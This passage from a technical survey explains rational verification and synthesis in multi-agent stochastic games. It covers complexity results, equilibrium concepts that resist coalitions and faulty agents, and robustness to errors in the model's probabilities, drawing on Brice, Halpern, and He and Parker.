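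If the agents have ω-regular or average-reward objectives, the problem is coNP-complete, so a "no" answer has a counterexample that a program can check in polynomial time. The problem becomes undecidable if each agent must keep a resource such as fuel or money from falling below zero.

In games with chance and expected payoffs, checking a controller against every rational response is undecidable even when the controller is fixed. We can add a controller that has no choices to the two-counter game of Ummels and Wojtczak, and let it win exactly when player 0 loses. The controller then has a positive probability of winning against every rational response exactly when no equilibrium lets player 0 win with probability 1. No algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether such an equilibrium exists.

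| Problem | Chance | What the agents want | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property holds in some or every Nash equilibrium | No | LTL goals | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Property holds against every Nash response to a fixed controller | No | ω-regular objectives or average reward | coNP-complete |
| Property holds in some or every Nash equilibrium | Yes | LTL goals with probability 1 | 2EXPTIME-complete |
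| Property holds in some deterministic Nash equilibrium | Yes | The highest probability of an LTL goal | Undecidable |
| A given profile is a Nash equilibrium | Yes, with a deadline | The highest probability of reaching a target | EXPTIME-complete |
| A given profile is subgame-perfect | Yes, with a deadline | The highest probability of reaching a target | In PSPACE |

The computational complexity also depends on the specification language. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) shows that, for agents with average rewards, E-Nash is PSPACE-complete if the property is written in LTL and has lower complexity if it is written in GR(1), a more restricted language. These results apply to games without chance.

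In *rational synthesis*, a program constructs a controller rather than checking a given one. The controller's strategy must ensure the property under every rational response by the other agents, so this is the Stackelberg problem again. EVE's synthesis instead constructs an equilibrium strategy for every agent. This is useful if one designer controls all the agents, but a manufacturer of a single robot needs a strategy that works with whatever rational response the others choose.

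Rational synthesis can be harder than verification. For games with ω-regular objectives and no chance, Brice cites an exponential-time algorithm if the other agents play Nash responses, and a doubly exponential-time one if their responses are subgame-perfect. Whether any algorithm exists for average rewards with several other agents is an open question.

### When no rational response exists

A statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true, so if no rational response to a controller exists, the controller satisfies every property "against all rational responses". For example, hide-or-run has no equilibrium without a time limit, so the statements "the runner gets home in every equilibrium" and "the snowball hits the runner in every equilibrium" are both true.

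The same thing can happen without chance or simultaneous moves. Suppose players A and B take turns deciding whether to stop or pass, and care about their average reward per step. If A stops, each gets 1 per step from then on. If B stops, each gets 2. If neither ever stops, A gets 0 and B gets 3.

This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in deterministic strategies. In such an equilibrium, somebody must eventually stop after any history, since A would otherwise get 0 and could get 1 by stopping. Whenever B has the move, B must be the one who eventually stops, because if A were going to stop first, B would stop just before that to get 2 instead of 1. A therefore gets 2 by passing and never stops. But then B can get 3 by always passing, so B never stops either, which contradicts the requirement that somebody eventually stops.

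If we add a controller that has no choices and always gets 0, it passes the test for a payoff greater than 1 against every subgame-perfect response, because no such responses exist. Brice discusses an example of this kind and calls the phenomenon the *temptation of chaos*.

The problem can be worse in synthesis, because a program may find a controller that leaves the other agents with no rational response. For example, a controller might give another agent a payoff of $1 - 1/k$ if the agent acts in round $k$. The agent always gains by waiting one more round but gets nothing if it never acts, so it has no best response. A synthesis program that requires the property only against best responses would accept this controller whatever it did to everyone else. Brice shows that a controller with unlimited memory can create a similar situation even in games with discounted rewards, where there is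 always a rational response to a controller with finite memory.

Brice repairs the definition by considering the responses that are *as rational as possible*. A response is ε-subgame-perfect if no other agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone after any history. The repaired test takes the smallest ε for which such a response exists and requires the property to hold against every response that is ε-subgame-perfect for that ε. If rational responses exist, then ε = 0 and the test is unchanged.

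In the game between A and B, the smallest ε is 1. If both players plan to stop whenever they have the move, A could gain 1 by passing, and B could gain nothing by deviating. No smaller ε works, because every step of the contradiction involved a gain of exactly 1. The controller gets 0 against every 1-subgame-perfect response, so it now correctly fails the test.

For games with average rewards and no chance, Brice proves that the repaired problem is P^NP-complete. P^NP is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. Here, the program finds the smallest ε by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, using the solver each time to check whether an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. This takes only polynomially many calls, because the smallest ε is a fraction with a short description. One more call determines whether any equilibrium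 with that ε violates the property.

A simpler precaution is to check that an equilibrium exists before trusting a claim about all equilibria. This check is the E-Nash problem for a property that is always true (Gutierrez et al., 2021).

### How much to assume about the other agents

Worst-case promises suit some systems. Brice gives the example of a hospital elevator, which should reach every requested floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing the button for the first floor. But such promises would be useless for a self-driving car. If all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the safest strategy is to leave the car in a garage. A designer who wants the car to drive has to make some assumption about how other drivers behave.

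Brice and colleagues argue that identifying the goals of a person or a complex robot may be easier than modeling their behavior in detail. For example, we can reasonably assume that most drivers want to reach their destination without crashing, even though we can't predict how each one will steer. If there are several other agents, assuming that they respond rationally also means assuming that they have all settled on the same equilibrium among themselves.

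A guarantee that assumes the others respond rationally can fail if the designer is even slightly wrong about their goals. In the stag hunt, player 1 gets 6 by committing to cooperate, because full cooperation is worth 9 to the coalition. If full cooperation is worth only 5, the coalition does better when only one member cooperates, which gives it 6, and player 1 gets 4. If both options are worth less than 4 to the coalition, neither member cooperates and player 1 gets 0.

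Player 1 can limit its losses by cooperating only some of the time. The coalition will cooperate fully only if its payoff from doing so, when player 1 also cooperates, is at least the value in the last column of the table.

| Player 1's probability of cooperating | Payoff against a rational coalition | Payoff whatever the coalition does | Full cooperation must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
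| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 0.5 | 6.67 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | (coalition doesn't cooperate) |

Cooperating half the time raises player 1's worst-case payoff from 0 to 1 but weakens the coalition's incentive to cooperate. The promise then fails if the designer has overestimated the value of 9 by as much as 1, compared with 3 if player 1 always cooperates. A designer should therefore have player 1 always cooperate when confident about the coalition's goals, and choose the guaranteed payoff of 2 when knowing almost nothing about them.

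## What if several agents deviate together, or one malfunctions?

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating alone. Two agents may still be able to gain by deviating together, and the definition does not limit how much one agent's deviation can harm the others. At the intersection, for example, car 2 has good reason not to enter out of turn, but if a software fault makes it do so, car 1's payoff falls from 5 to −1000.

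*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) uses a simple game to show the first gap, and changing one payoff makes the game show both gaps. Suppose three robots share a charging station, and each can follow the charging schedule or ignore it.

| Robots that ignore the schedule | Payoff to each robot that ignores it | Payoff to each robot that keeps to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
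| Two | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | – |

If all three keep to the schedule, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that ignores it alone still gets 1. But two robots can ignore the schedule together and get 2 each. A single robot can also ignore it at no cost to itself, which leaves the other two with nothing. (In Halpern's version, a lone deviator gets 0.)

### Deviating together

A *strong Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which no group of agents can all gain by deviating together. Keeping to the schedule is not a strong Nash equilibrium, since any two robots can raise their payoffs from 1 to 2 by deviating together.

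A *k-resilient* equilibrium, an idea that Halpern traces to Aumann's work in 1959, is stricter for groups of up to $k$ agents. No member may gain, even at the expense of the rest of the group:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*_{-C},\,\sigma_C}(X_i) \le \mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*}(X_i) \quad\text{for every group } C \text{ of at most } k \text{ agents, every } \sigma_C \text{ and every } i \in C.$$

The difference matters in another equilibrium of the charging game, where robots A and B ignore the schedule and C keeps to it, with payoffs (2, 2, 0). This is a strong Nash equilibrium, because A and B already have the highest possible payoff and C can't gain alone. But it isn't 2-resilient. If B returns to the schedule while C ignores it, C's payoff rises from 0 to 2 and B's falls from 2 to 0. B would agree to this only if C compensated it or both had the same owner. Resilience is the safer test in such cases.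 *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) gives the example of one person who controls both a laptop and a phone on a network.

Both tests can be impossible to pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, but both would gain if both cooperated. A weaker concept, *coalition-proof* equilibrium, suits players who can talk but can't make binding commitments, according to *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024). This concept allows mutual defection because each player would break an agreement to cooperate.

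### Harming others at no cost

In *Games with Secure Equilibria*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński assume that each of two players first maximizes its own payoff and then, among equally good strategies, prefers the one worst for the other player. A *secure equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player can hurt the other without lowering its own payoff. The paper describes this equilibrium as an enforceable contract.

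This assumption can rule out good outcomes. In one of their examples, player 1 can either end the game, so that both players lose, or pass the move to player 2, who chooses whether both win or only player 2 wins. Both winning is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't secure, because player 2 can make player 1 lose and still win. The only secure outcome is that player 1 ends the game and both lose.

With more than two players, a definition of secure equilibrium must also cover deviations that hurt one opponent and help another. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (De Pril, Flesch and colleagues, 2014) allows these. Among deviations that leave the deviator's payoff unchanged, it rules out only those that hurt at least one opponent and help none. If the definition ruled out hurting any opponent, an equilibrium might not exist. Suppose player 1 always gets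 1 but chooses which of two other players gets 2 and which gets 0. Whichever player it favors, it could hurt that player by switching, without changing its own payoff.

Keeping to the charging schedule isn't secure. With Halpern's original payoffs it would be secure, since a lone deviator would also lose, but two robots could still gain at the third's expense. Brice therefore combines security with protection against groups in the *strong secure equilibrium*, where no group can make an outsider worse off without making at least one of its own members worse off.

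Brice's main application is protocols that let agents who don't trust each other exchange goods. Suppose Adélaïde wants to buy digital art from Barthélémy. Whoever sends first risks getting nothing back. They could use a trusted third party, but one may not be available. Brice considers three agents, Adélaïde, Barthélémy and Capucine, who each have infinitely many items to exchange with the other two. They take turns as the intermediary, and if one of them cheats, the others stop trading with it.

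Adélaïde and Capucine could still cheat Barthélémy while Capucine is the intermediary. Adélaïde would gain, but Barthélémy would stop trading with both. Capucine would gain nothing and lose its future exchanges with Barthélémy, so it has no reason to help. The protocol depends on Capucine valuing those exchanges. To model an agent that might do anything, Brice gives it an objective that it always achieves, so nothing can deter it. A fully trusted agent is one that loses whenever any other agent does, so it never joins a harmful group.

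A strong secure profile can still have a bad outcome. If all three robots ignore the charging schedule, they all get 0, the lowest possible payoff, so no deviation can hurt anyone. The profile is therefore strong secure, although all three robots would gain by returning to the schedule. Brice's definition also permits deviations that help the deviator and harm nobody, so a strong secure profile need not be a Nash equilibrium. This matters little for protocols in which every agent achieves its objective, because no agent can do better.

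### When an agent malfunctions

A broken robot may harm others even if it also harms itself, so secure equilibria don't protect against it. A profile is *t-immune* if no group of up to $t$ agents can lower anyone else's payoff, whatever it does:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*_{-T},\,\sigma_T}(X_j) \ge \mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*}(X_j) \quad\text{for every group } T \text{ of at most } t \text{ agents, every } \sigma_T \text{ and every } j \notin T.$$

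With $t = n-1$, each agent's equilibrium payoff becomes a worst-case guarantee. Brenguier also allows a tolerance $r$, so the agents that don't deviate may lose up to $r$. The charging schedule is 1-immune only if $r$ is at least 1.

Halpern gives an example in which resilience provides no protection against malfunctions. A group of agents is bargaining, and each gets 2 if they all stay. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size can gain by leaving, but a single departure reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0. Suppose there are 100 agents and each has a 1% chance of leaving because of a fault. The probability that an agent's 99 partners all stay is $0.99^{99}$, or about 37%. The expected payoff from staying is therefore about 0.74, compared with 1 from leaving, so even this small fault rate gives every agent a reason to leave.

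Halpern calls a profile *(k, t)-robust* if it is k-resilient and t-immune. *Gamu Blue* (2024) also defines a condition that covers collusion and faults together, requiring that a coalition have nothing to gain even while $t$ other agents misbehave. Apart from ordinary Nash equilibria, which are (1, 0)-robust, robust equilibria don't exist in every game.

A trusted mediator can make possible equilibria that withstand $k$ colluding agents and $t$ faulty ones, much as a traffic light makes a correlated equilibrium possible. Halpern and several co-authors worked out when agents can replace the mediator by sending each other messages. Agents can always do this if there are more than $3k+3t$ of them, even without knowing each other's payoffs. Protection against one colluder and one faulty agent therefore takes at least seven agents. With cryptography and a public-key infrastructure, more than $k+t$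 agents are enough for an approximate version, so three would be enough in the same example. These results concern games in which each agent acts once, after any messages.

Many equilibria in longer games rely on threats, which can make malfunctions worse. Brenguier points out that the agents may punish a deviator without regard for anyone else's payoff, so one faulty device can block an entire protocol. *Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) introduced *doomsday equilibria*, which take such threats to the extreme. Every agent achieves its objective if all follow the plan, but if any group makes even one other agent fail, everybody fails. This deters any group whose members care about their own objectives, but if the cause is a bug, the threat only spreads the damage.

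A designer can also prepare for unplanned behavior by computing many good strategies instead of one. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to enter a region alone while a second robot moves around the same floor. The robot can succeed with probability 1 if it keeps a positive probability of moving in either direction at certain points. The guarantee doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, so the robot can adjust them to the second robot's observed habits and get there sooner. Earlier strategy templates for turn-based games also help a controller cope with faults in its own actuators. The 2026 method covers worst-case guarantees in two-player games without chance moves.

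### Deviations that require perfect precision

Malfunctions are a reason to demand more of an equilibrium, but imprecise agents may also be a reason to demand less. Bouyer, Markey and Stan (2016), in *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games*, ignore a deviation if a small error in carrying it out could remove the gain. A profile $\sigma^*$ is an *equilibrium under ε-imprecise deviations* if, for every player $i$ and every deviation $\sigma_i'$, there is a strategy $\sigma_i''$ such that

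$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*_{-i},\,\sigma_i''}(X_i) \le \mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*}(X_i),$$

where $\sigma_i''$ differs from $\sigma_i'$ by at most ε in the probability of any action.

In hide-or-run, suppose the opponent throws immediately and the runner runs with probability ε. The runner gets home with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and would certainly get home if it always hid. But a runner that tries to always hide might still run with probability ε, in which case it gains nothing by switching, so the profile counts as an equilibrium.

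The gain from a precise deviation can be much larger. In another example from Bouyer and colleagues, two players take turns, and each can stop or continue. Whoever stops gets 1/3 and the other gets 1, while both get 0 if neither ever stops. If each stops with probability 0.01 on every turn, both expect about 0.67. A player that never stops would get 1. The profile still counts as an equilibrium for ε = 0.01 under their definition, because a player that tries never to stop might still stop with probability 0.01, as before.

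These equilibria exist whenever payoffs depend only on the final state and are 0 if play never ends, even in games with chance and simultaneous moves. But their guarantee is weaker than that of a Nash equilibrium, because it holds only if deviators are imprecise, and software can easily follow a rule like "never stop". It also covers only one deviator and doesn't limit the harm to others.

### Finding and checking these equilibria

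For one-shot games, *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2017) shows that a program can check a strong Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. Finding one took the paper's algorithm about 100 times as long as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

For strong secure equilibria, Brice adapts a construction by Brenguier that turns the question of whether the required equilibrium exists into a game between two fictional players, Prover and Challenger. Prover proposes each move, and Challenger either accepts it or makes a different one. If Challenger makes a different move, the agent who controls the current state is added to a list of deviators. Challenger wins if every agent on the list gets at least its promised payoff while some other agent gets less. If nobody has deviated, Challenger wins when the promised result doesn't occur. Prover can always win exactly when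 the equilibrium exists.

With 20 agents, there are more than a million possible lists. But a list can only grow during play, so a program can handle one list at a time and reuse its memory. The problem is PSPACE-complete for *parity games*, a standard form of game with ω-regular objectives.

| Concept | Games | Chance moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Two players, turn-based, ω-regular | No | An algorithm finds the best secure payoffs |
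| Secure | Turn-based, with a deadline or discounting | Yes | Always exists |
| Strong secure | Turn-based, parity | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Doomsday | Turn-based, reaching a target | No | Polynomial time |
| Doomsday | Turn-based, avoiding bad states | No | PSPACE-complete |
| (k, t)-robust | Simultaneous moves, average reward, deterministic strategies | No | PSPACE-complete |
| (k, t)-robust | The same, stationary strategies | No | In EXPSPACE (exponential memory) |
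| (k, t)-robust | The same, any strategies | No | Undecidable |
| Imprecise deviations | Simultaneous moves, non-negative payoffs at the end | Yes | Polynomial memory to find a stationary one |

The rows on coalitions and faults all cover only games without chance. In a game with chance, an engineer can still *check* a given stationary profile for resilience and immunity. As with a Nash equilibrium, this only requires solving MDPs. For resilience, a whole coalition deviates to maximize one member's payoff. Ten agents form 45 pairs with two members each, so checking 2-resilience takes 90 MDPs. Checking 1-immunity takes another 90, one for each combination of a faulty agent and a possible victim.

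### Can the members of a group share a coin?

In each of these MDPs, we can treat the coalition as a single player without changing the answer. The coalition has one objective and faces fixed strategies, so it has an optimal strategy that doesn't randomise. In other problems, the answer depends on whether the members can coordinate their random choices.

Suppose two guard robots have to stop a third robot that has deviated from the plan. It will flee through one of two exits, and they can stop it only if both block the exit it chooses. If the guards share a coin that the third robot can't see, they can pick the same exit at random and stop it with probability 1/2. If they randomise independently and choose the left exit with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they stop it with probability

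$$\min\big(pq,\ (1-p)(1-q)\big) \le \tfrac14.$$

The third robot therefore escapes with probability 3/4, instead of the 1/2 it would have if the guards shared a coin. If following the plan gives it a payoff of 0.6 and escaping is worth 1, the threat deters it only if the guards share a coin. A program that treats the guards as one player would wrongly accept the plan as an equilibrium for guards without a shared coin.

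In the stopping games that Henzinger and Thejaswini analysed in their July 2026 work, the other players may need to randomise to punish one who deviates, but they have no common source of randomness. Henzinger and Thejaswini therefore couldn't reduce the punishment to a two-player game, as earlier work had done. This problem doesn't arise in turn-based games with the usual objectives, because the group can punish a deviator without randomising.

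Shared randomness can also help a group that wants to deviate. Suppose two agents get 2 each by following a plan, but could instead compete for a prize of 5. If exactly one agent reaches for the prize, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, both get 0. If they use a shared coin to decide who reaches, each expects 2.5, so the plan isn't a strong Nash equilibrium. Without a shared coin, they can't both expect more than 2, so the plan is a strong Nash equilibrium. Deviators can find a coin more easily than punishers can, because they can use any random event they both see, while punishers need one that is hidden from their target.

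PRISM-games treats each coalition as one player, which assumes that its members share a source of randomness they may not have. It can therefore underestimate, but never overestimate, what one robot can guarantee against all the others. However, it can overestimate what a coalition can guarantee. It would report that the two guards can stop the third robot with probability 1/2, but guards with separate controllers can guarantee only 1/4 unless the designer gives them a shared secret source of random numbers.

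## Do the guarantees survive errors in the model?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the transition probabilities are exact. In the grid model, obstacles push a diagonally moving robot off course with probability 0.25, but an engineer who measured this on a real floor would have only an estimate. Estimating a single probability near 0.5 to within 0.001, with 95% confidence, takes almost a million observations.

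### Small errors over a limited time

If the game has a deadline, small errors in the model can weaken the guarantees only by a limited amount. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Suppose that, for every state and joint action, the true distribution over next states is within total variation distance $\delta$ of the model's.

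If the model and the real system start from the same state with the same strategies, we can match their random outcomes so that, at each step, both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability that they have followed the same path for $T$ steps is then at least $(1-\delta)^T$, which is at least $1 - T\delta$. If they have, either both have reached the target or neither has. The probability of reaching the target within $T$ steps therefore differs between them by at most $T\delta$, whatever the strategies.

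Let $V_i$ be player $i$'s probability of success in the model and $V_i'$ the one in the real system. If $\sigma^*$ is an equilibrium of the model, then for any deviation $\sigma_i$

$$V_i'(\sigma^*_{-i},\sigma_i) \;\le\; V_i(\sigma^*_{-i},\sigma_i) + T\delta \;\le\; V_i(\sigma^*) + T\delta \;\le\; V_i'(\sigma^*) + 2T\delta.$$

An exact equilibrium of the model is therefore a $2T\delta$-equilibrium of the real system, because a deviation may do up to $T\delta$ better than the model predicts and the equilibrium up to $T\delta$ worse. With $T = 20$ and $\delta = 0.001$, no agent can gain more than 0.04 by deviating. If everyone follows the profile, a predicted success probability of 0.99 is at least 0.97 in the real system.

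This argument also covers events that the model leaves out, such as a breakdown, if their total probability is at most $\delta$ per step. It doesn't cover mistakes about the agents' objectives.

Errors add up faster when the objective is a total reward. By step $j$, the model and the real system have separated with probability at most $j\delta$. If the rewards per step lie in a range of width $R$, the expected total over $T$ steps changes by at most

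$$R\delta\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (T-1)) = \tfrac12 R\,\delta\, T(T-1).$$

With the same numbers and $R = 1$, this is 0.19.

Without a deadline, $T\delta$ grows without limit, and the real error can reach 1. If a parked robot is never hit in the model but is hit with probability 0.001 per step in reality, the probability of an eventual collision is 1 instead of 0. Solan's earlier bound of $4n\eta$ still holds without a deadline, because it assumes that every probability has a *relative* error of at most $\eta$, so a transition with probability 0 in the model must also be impossible in reality. But to guarantee an error below 0.02 in the 226-state robot game, $\eta$ has to be at most about 0.00002.

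### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

These bounds do not use the structure of the game and are calculated as if every error did as much harm as possible. He and Parker instead calculate how much harm errors can do in a particular game. In an *interval concurrent stochastic game*, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and the true distribution can be any that respects them. We write $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of all transition functions that satisfy these lower and upper bounds.

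To find a guaranteed value, they introduce a fictional player, *nature*, who chooses the probabilities and sides with the opponent. Player 1's robust guaranteed value is

$$\sup_{\sigma_1}\, \inf_{\sigma_2}\, \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2,P}_s(X).$$

Since nature and player 2 have the same objective, we can treat them as one player. This gives an ordinary zero-sum game with extra states. The two original players choose a joint action, and then the combined opponent chooses a distribution for it. He and Parker prove that the value of this game is the robust guaranteed value. The opponent can choose from infinitely many distributions, but only the corners of the set matter, because the expected value is linear in the probabilities.

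The program never has to build the larger game, because nature's best choice is easy to compute. Suppose a robot moves diagonally and ends up in one of three cells:

| Cell | Model's probability | Interval | Chance of success from there | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cell | 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Free neighbour | 0.125 | 0.115 to 0.135 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Neighbour with a parked robot | 0.125 | 0.115 to 0.135 | 0 | 0.135 |

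Nature first gives each cell its lower bound, which leaves a probability of 0.03 to distribute. It gives as much of this as possible to the worst cell, then to the next worst. The robot's chance of success falls from 0.775 to 0.766. PRISM-games does this calculation for every joint action and then solves the one-shot game in each state as before.

The value is the same if nature must commit to its probabilities before the players move. A robot that doesn't know the true probabilities can therefore guarantee itself as much as it could if it knew they were the worst possible.

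### An equilibrium for every possible model

A *robust Nash equilibrium* is a profile that remains a Nash equilibrium for every choice of probabilities within the intervals:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\sigma^*,P}_s(X_i) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{(\sigma^*_{-i},\,\sigma_i),P}_s(X_i) \quad\text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P},\ i \text{ and } \sigma_i.$$

Such an equilibrium may not exist, even if every game with exact probabilities in the intervals has a Nash equilibrium. In an example from He and Parker, only player 2's choice matters. Action $b_1$ succeeds with probability $p$ and action $b_2$ with probability $q$. If player 2 chooses $b_1$ with probability $\alpha$, it succeeds with probability

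$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha)\,q.$$

If $p > q$, the only best choice is $\alpha = 1$, and if $p < q$, it is $\alpha = 0$. When the intervals allow both cases, no single $\alpha$ is best in both, so no robust equilibrium exists.

Approximate robust equilibria do exist if the tolerance is large enough. Suppose $p$ and $q$ can each be anything from 0.45 to 0.55. If player 2 tosses a fair coin, it can never gain more than 0.05 by switching, and no other strategy has a lower maximum gain. Always choosing $b_1$ is an exact equilibrium of the model with $p = q = 0.5$, but player 2 could gain 0.1 by switching from it when $p = 0.45$ and $q = 0.55$. The error in that model is $\delta = 0.05$ and there is one step, so the gain is exactly $2T\delta$. The simple bound therefore cannot be improved in general.

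The definition is strict because it considers what player 2 could gain if it knew $p$ and $q$. A player who knows only the intervals has no clear reason to switch, since its worst case is 0.45 whatever it does. The strict definition makes sense for agents that may know more than the designer, such as a robot that has made the same choice thousands of times and may have learned which action works better.

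The same example contradicts He and Parker's claim that, in zero-sum games, robust equilibria coincide with equilibria of the game with nature as an opponent. Suppose player 1 wants player 2 to fail, and nature sides with player 1. Always choosing $b_1$ is then optimal for player 2, because it guarantees 0.45 and nothing guarantees more. This strategy belongs to an equilibrium of the game with nature as an opponent, but not to a robust equilibrium, because player 2 could still gain by switching when $q > p$. The claim is therefore false under their own definition, but their result about the guaranteed value doesn't depend on it and still holds.

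### Why the candidates need a second check

When two agents have different goals that aren't opposed, nature can't simply side with one of them. He and Parker make nature a third player who minimizes the sum of the two agents' values, because they want the equilibrium with the best worst-case total. But an equilibrium of this three-player game isn't always robust. In their example, $p$ can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and the payoffs are:

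| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0.2, 0.7 | $2p$, $1-p$ |

If both choose B, the total is $1 + p$, so nature picks $p = 0.2$. The payoffs are then 0.4 and 0.8, and neither player gains by switching to A. But if $p$ is really 0.4, player 2 gets 0.6 and would gain 0.1 by switching. Checking only nature's choice misses this because the value of $p$ that is worst for the total is best for player 2.

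The program therefore tests each candidate again, once for each player. It fixes the other player's strategy and finds the most the player could gain by deviating, using the probabilities in the intervals that most favor the deviator. This is an MDP with interval probabilities, which PRISM-games could already solve. The program discards the candidate if either player can gain more than the tolerance. In the example, both players choosing A passes the test, because a player who deviates gets 0.2 instead of 1 for every $p$.

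Equilibria in which players randomise often fail the test, because a change in the model's probabilities usually removes the indifference they depend on. To keep player 1 indifferent between A and B, player 2 must choose A with probability 0.2 when $p = 0.2$ and with probability 0.43 when $p = 0.4$.

The value that He and Parker assign to a player at an equilibrium can be higher than that player's worst case, because they define it using the probabilities that minimize the total. If both players choosing B had passed the test, player 2's value would have been 0.8, although player 2 could get as little as 0.6. An engineer who wants to guarantee a result for one robot should fix the profile and compute that robot's own worst case.

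The program can also miss a robust equilibrium because it keeps only one equilibrium for each state. Suppose $b_1$ and $b_2$ lead to a state $X$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and otherwise each player gets 1. In $X$ the players have two equilibria, one worth 3 to each of them and one worth 1. The program keeps the better one, so player 2 wants to reach $X$. As before, no choice between $b_1$ and $b_2$ is best for every $p$ and $q$, so the program stops without a solution. But if the players used the worse equilibrium in $X$, player 2 would always get 1 and could not gain by switching, so a robust equilibrium exists.

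### What the intervals can't express

The method works for two players or two coalitions. For equilibria without a deadline, both players must also reach their targets with probability 1 under every profile.

The intervals must be independent of each other. If the whole floor is equally slippery, the true probabilities rise and fall together, but nature can still choose a different slipperiness for each cell. With a deadline, it can also change the probabilities from one step to the next. A guaranteed value computed this way is still safe, though it may be too pessimistic. For equilibria, the program may reject a profile that would be stable for every realistic combination of probabilities.

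Every possible transition must also have a positive lower bound, so the intervals can't represent uncertainty about whether a transition is possible. This matters most when there is no deadline. A robot with at least a 0.001 probability of getting home at each step will eventually get there, but if the probability could be 0, it might never arrive. Extreme-risk equilibria have a similar limitation, since they don't require exact probabilities but do require knowing which transitions are possible.

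Intervals estimated from data must also all contain their true probabilities at the same time. If a model has 1,000 intervals and each has a 5% chance of missing the true probability, about 50 will miss it. The engineer needs much wider intervals or much more data to be confident that the guarantee applies.

He and Parker mention several other robust methods for games. Some cover only turn-based games or questions about whether something happens with probability 0 or 1. Others learn strategies from samples and give no verified guarantee.

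### What the experiments found

He and Parker tested their method on existing PRISM-games models. They didn't estimate intervals from data, but let every probability other than 0 and 1 vary by 0.01 in either direction, or by 1/257 in the Aloha models. These are some of the running times on a laptop-class processor:

| Model | States | What the program computed | Exact probabilities (seconds) | Intervals (seconds) |
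|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 12×12 grid | 20,450 | Guaranteed value | 16 | 32 |
| Aloha | 2,237,981 | Guaranteed value | 4,670 | 4,261 |
| Robots, 8×8 grid | 3,970 | Equilibrium | 1 | 55 |
| Robots, 12×12 grid | 20,450 | Equilibrium | 9 | 2,896 |
| Aloha with a deadline | 413,035 | Equilibrium | 4 | 3,306 |
| Medium access | 33,886 | Equilibrium | 1,148 | 6,109 |

Using intervals at most roughly doubles the time needed to compute a guaranteed value. In the large Aloha model, intervals reduce the time because the values converge in fewer iterations. Equilibria take far longer to compute, and the largest model that the program finished within two hours had about 413,000 states.

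He and Parker report results for 11 equilibrium properties. For one of them, in which each robot on the grid minimizes its expected cost of reaching its goal, no candidate passed the second check. The other ten had robust equilibria, at least for the model sizes for which the computation finished in time.

The loss from uncertainty grows with the length of the game. When both robots have to reach their goals without a crash, in as many steps as the grid is wide, the sum of their success probabilities falls from 1.55 to 1.50 on a 4×4 grid and from 0.49 to 0.40 on a 12×12 grid. The simple bound would be useless for the larger grid. A joint move can have nine outcomes, and if each probability can be off by 0.01, $\delta$ can be as large as 0.04. Over 12 steps, $T\delta$ is then 0.48 for each robot, about as large as the sum of 0.49 for both.

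The results for guaranteed costs look wrong, so engineers shouldn't use them as guarantees. In four of the case studies an agent or coalition minimizes a cost, and the reported cost with intervals is never higher than the cost with exact probabilities. On the 4×4 grid, for example, it falls from 4.55 to 4.39. The worst-case cost can't be lower than the original cost, because the intervals contain the original probabilities. The numbers would make sense if nature, which is supposed to oppose the agent, had minimized the cost too.

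### Agents that perceive through neural networks

Neither method helps much with an error in a continuous quantity such as an aircraft's altitude. If the model predicts exactly 500 feet and the aircraft is at 501, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong state, so $\delta = 1$. A small difference can also change what an agent perceives. For example, a neural network that outputs climb or descend advice for the pilot may give different outputs at 500 and 501 feet.

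Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, include neural networks in the model, along with any mistakes the networks make. In a *neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game*, the environment has a continuous state, such as the positions of two cars. Each agent has a neural network that turns this state into one of finitely many *percepts*, such as "the car is in the top left square". The percept and the agent's local state determine which actions the agent can take.

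The infinite number of states is manageable when calculating guaranteed values because the network divides the environment into finitely many regions, each with a single percept. In a parking example, cars move around a continuous square, and the network outputs which of 16 smaller squares a car is in. Two positions with the same percept can lead to different percepts after the same move, so the algorithm divides the regions further as it calculates. Under certain conditions on the model, the number of regions stays finite at each iteration, and the calculation converges to the guaranteed value for discounted rewards. The result then covers every starting position, including those close to a boundary where the percept changes.

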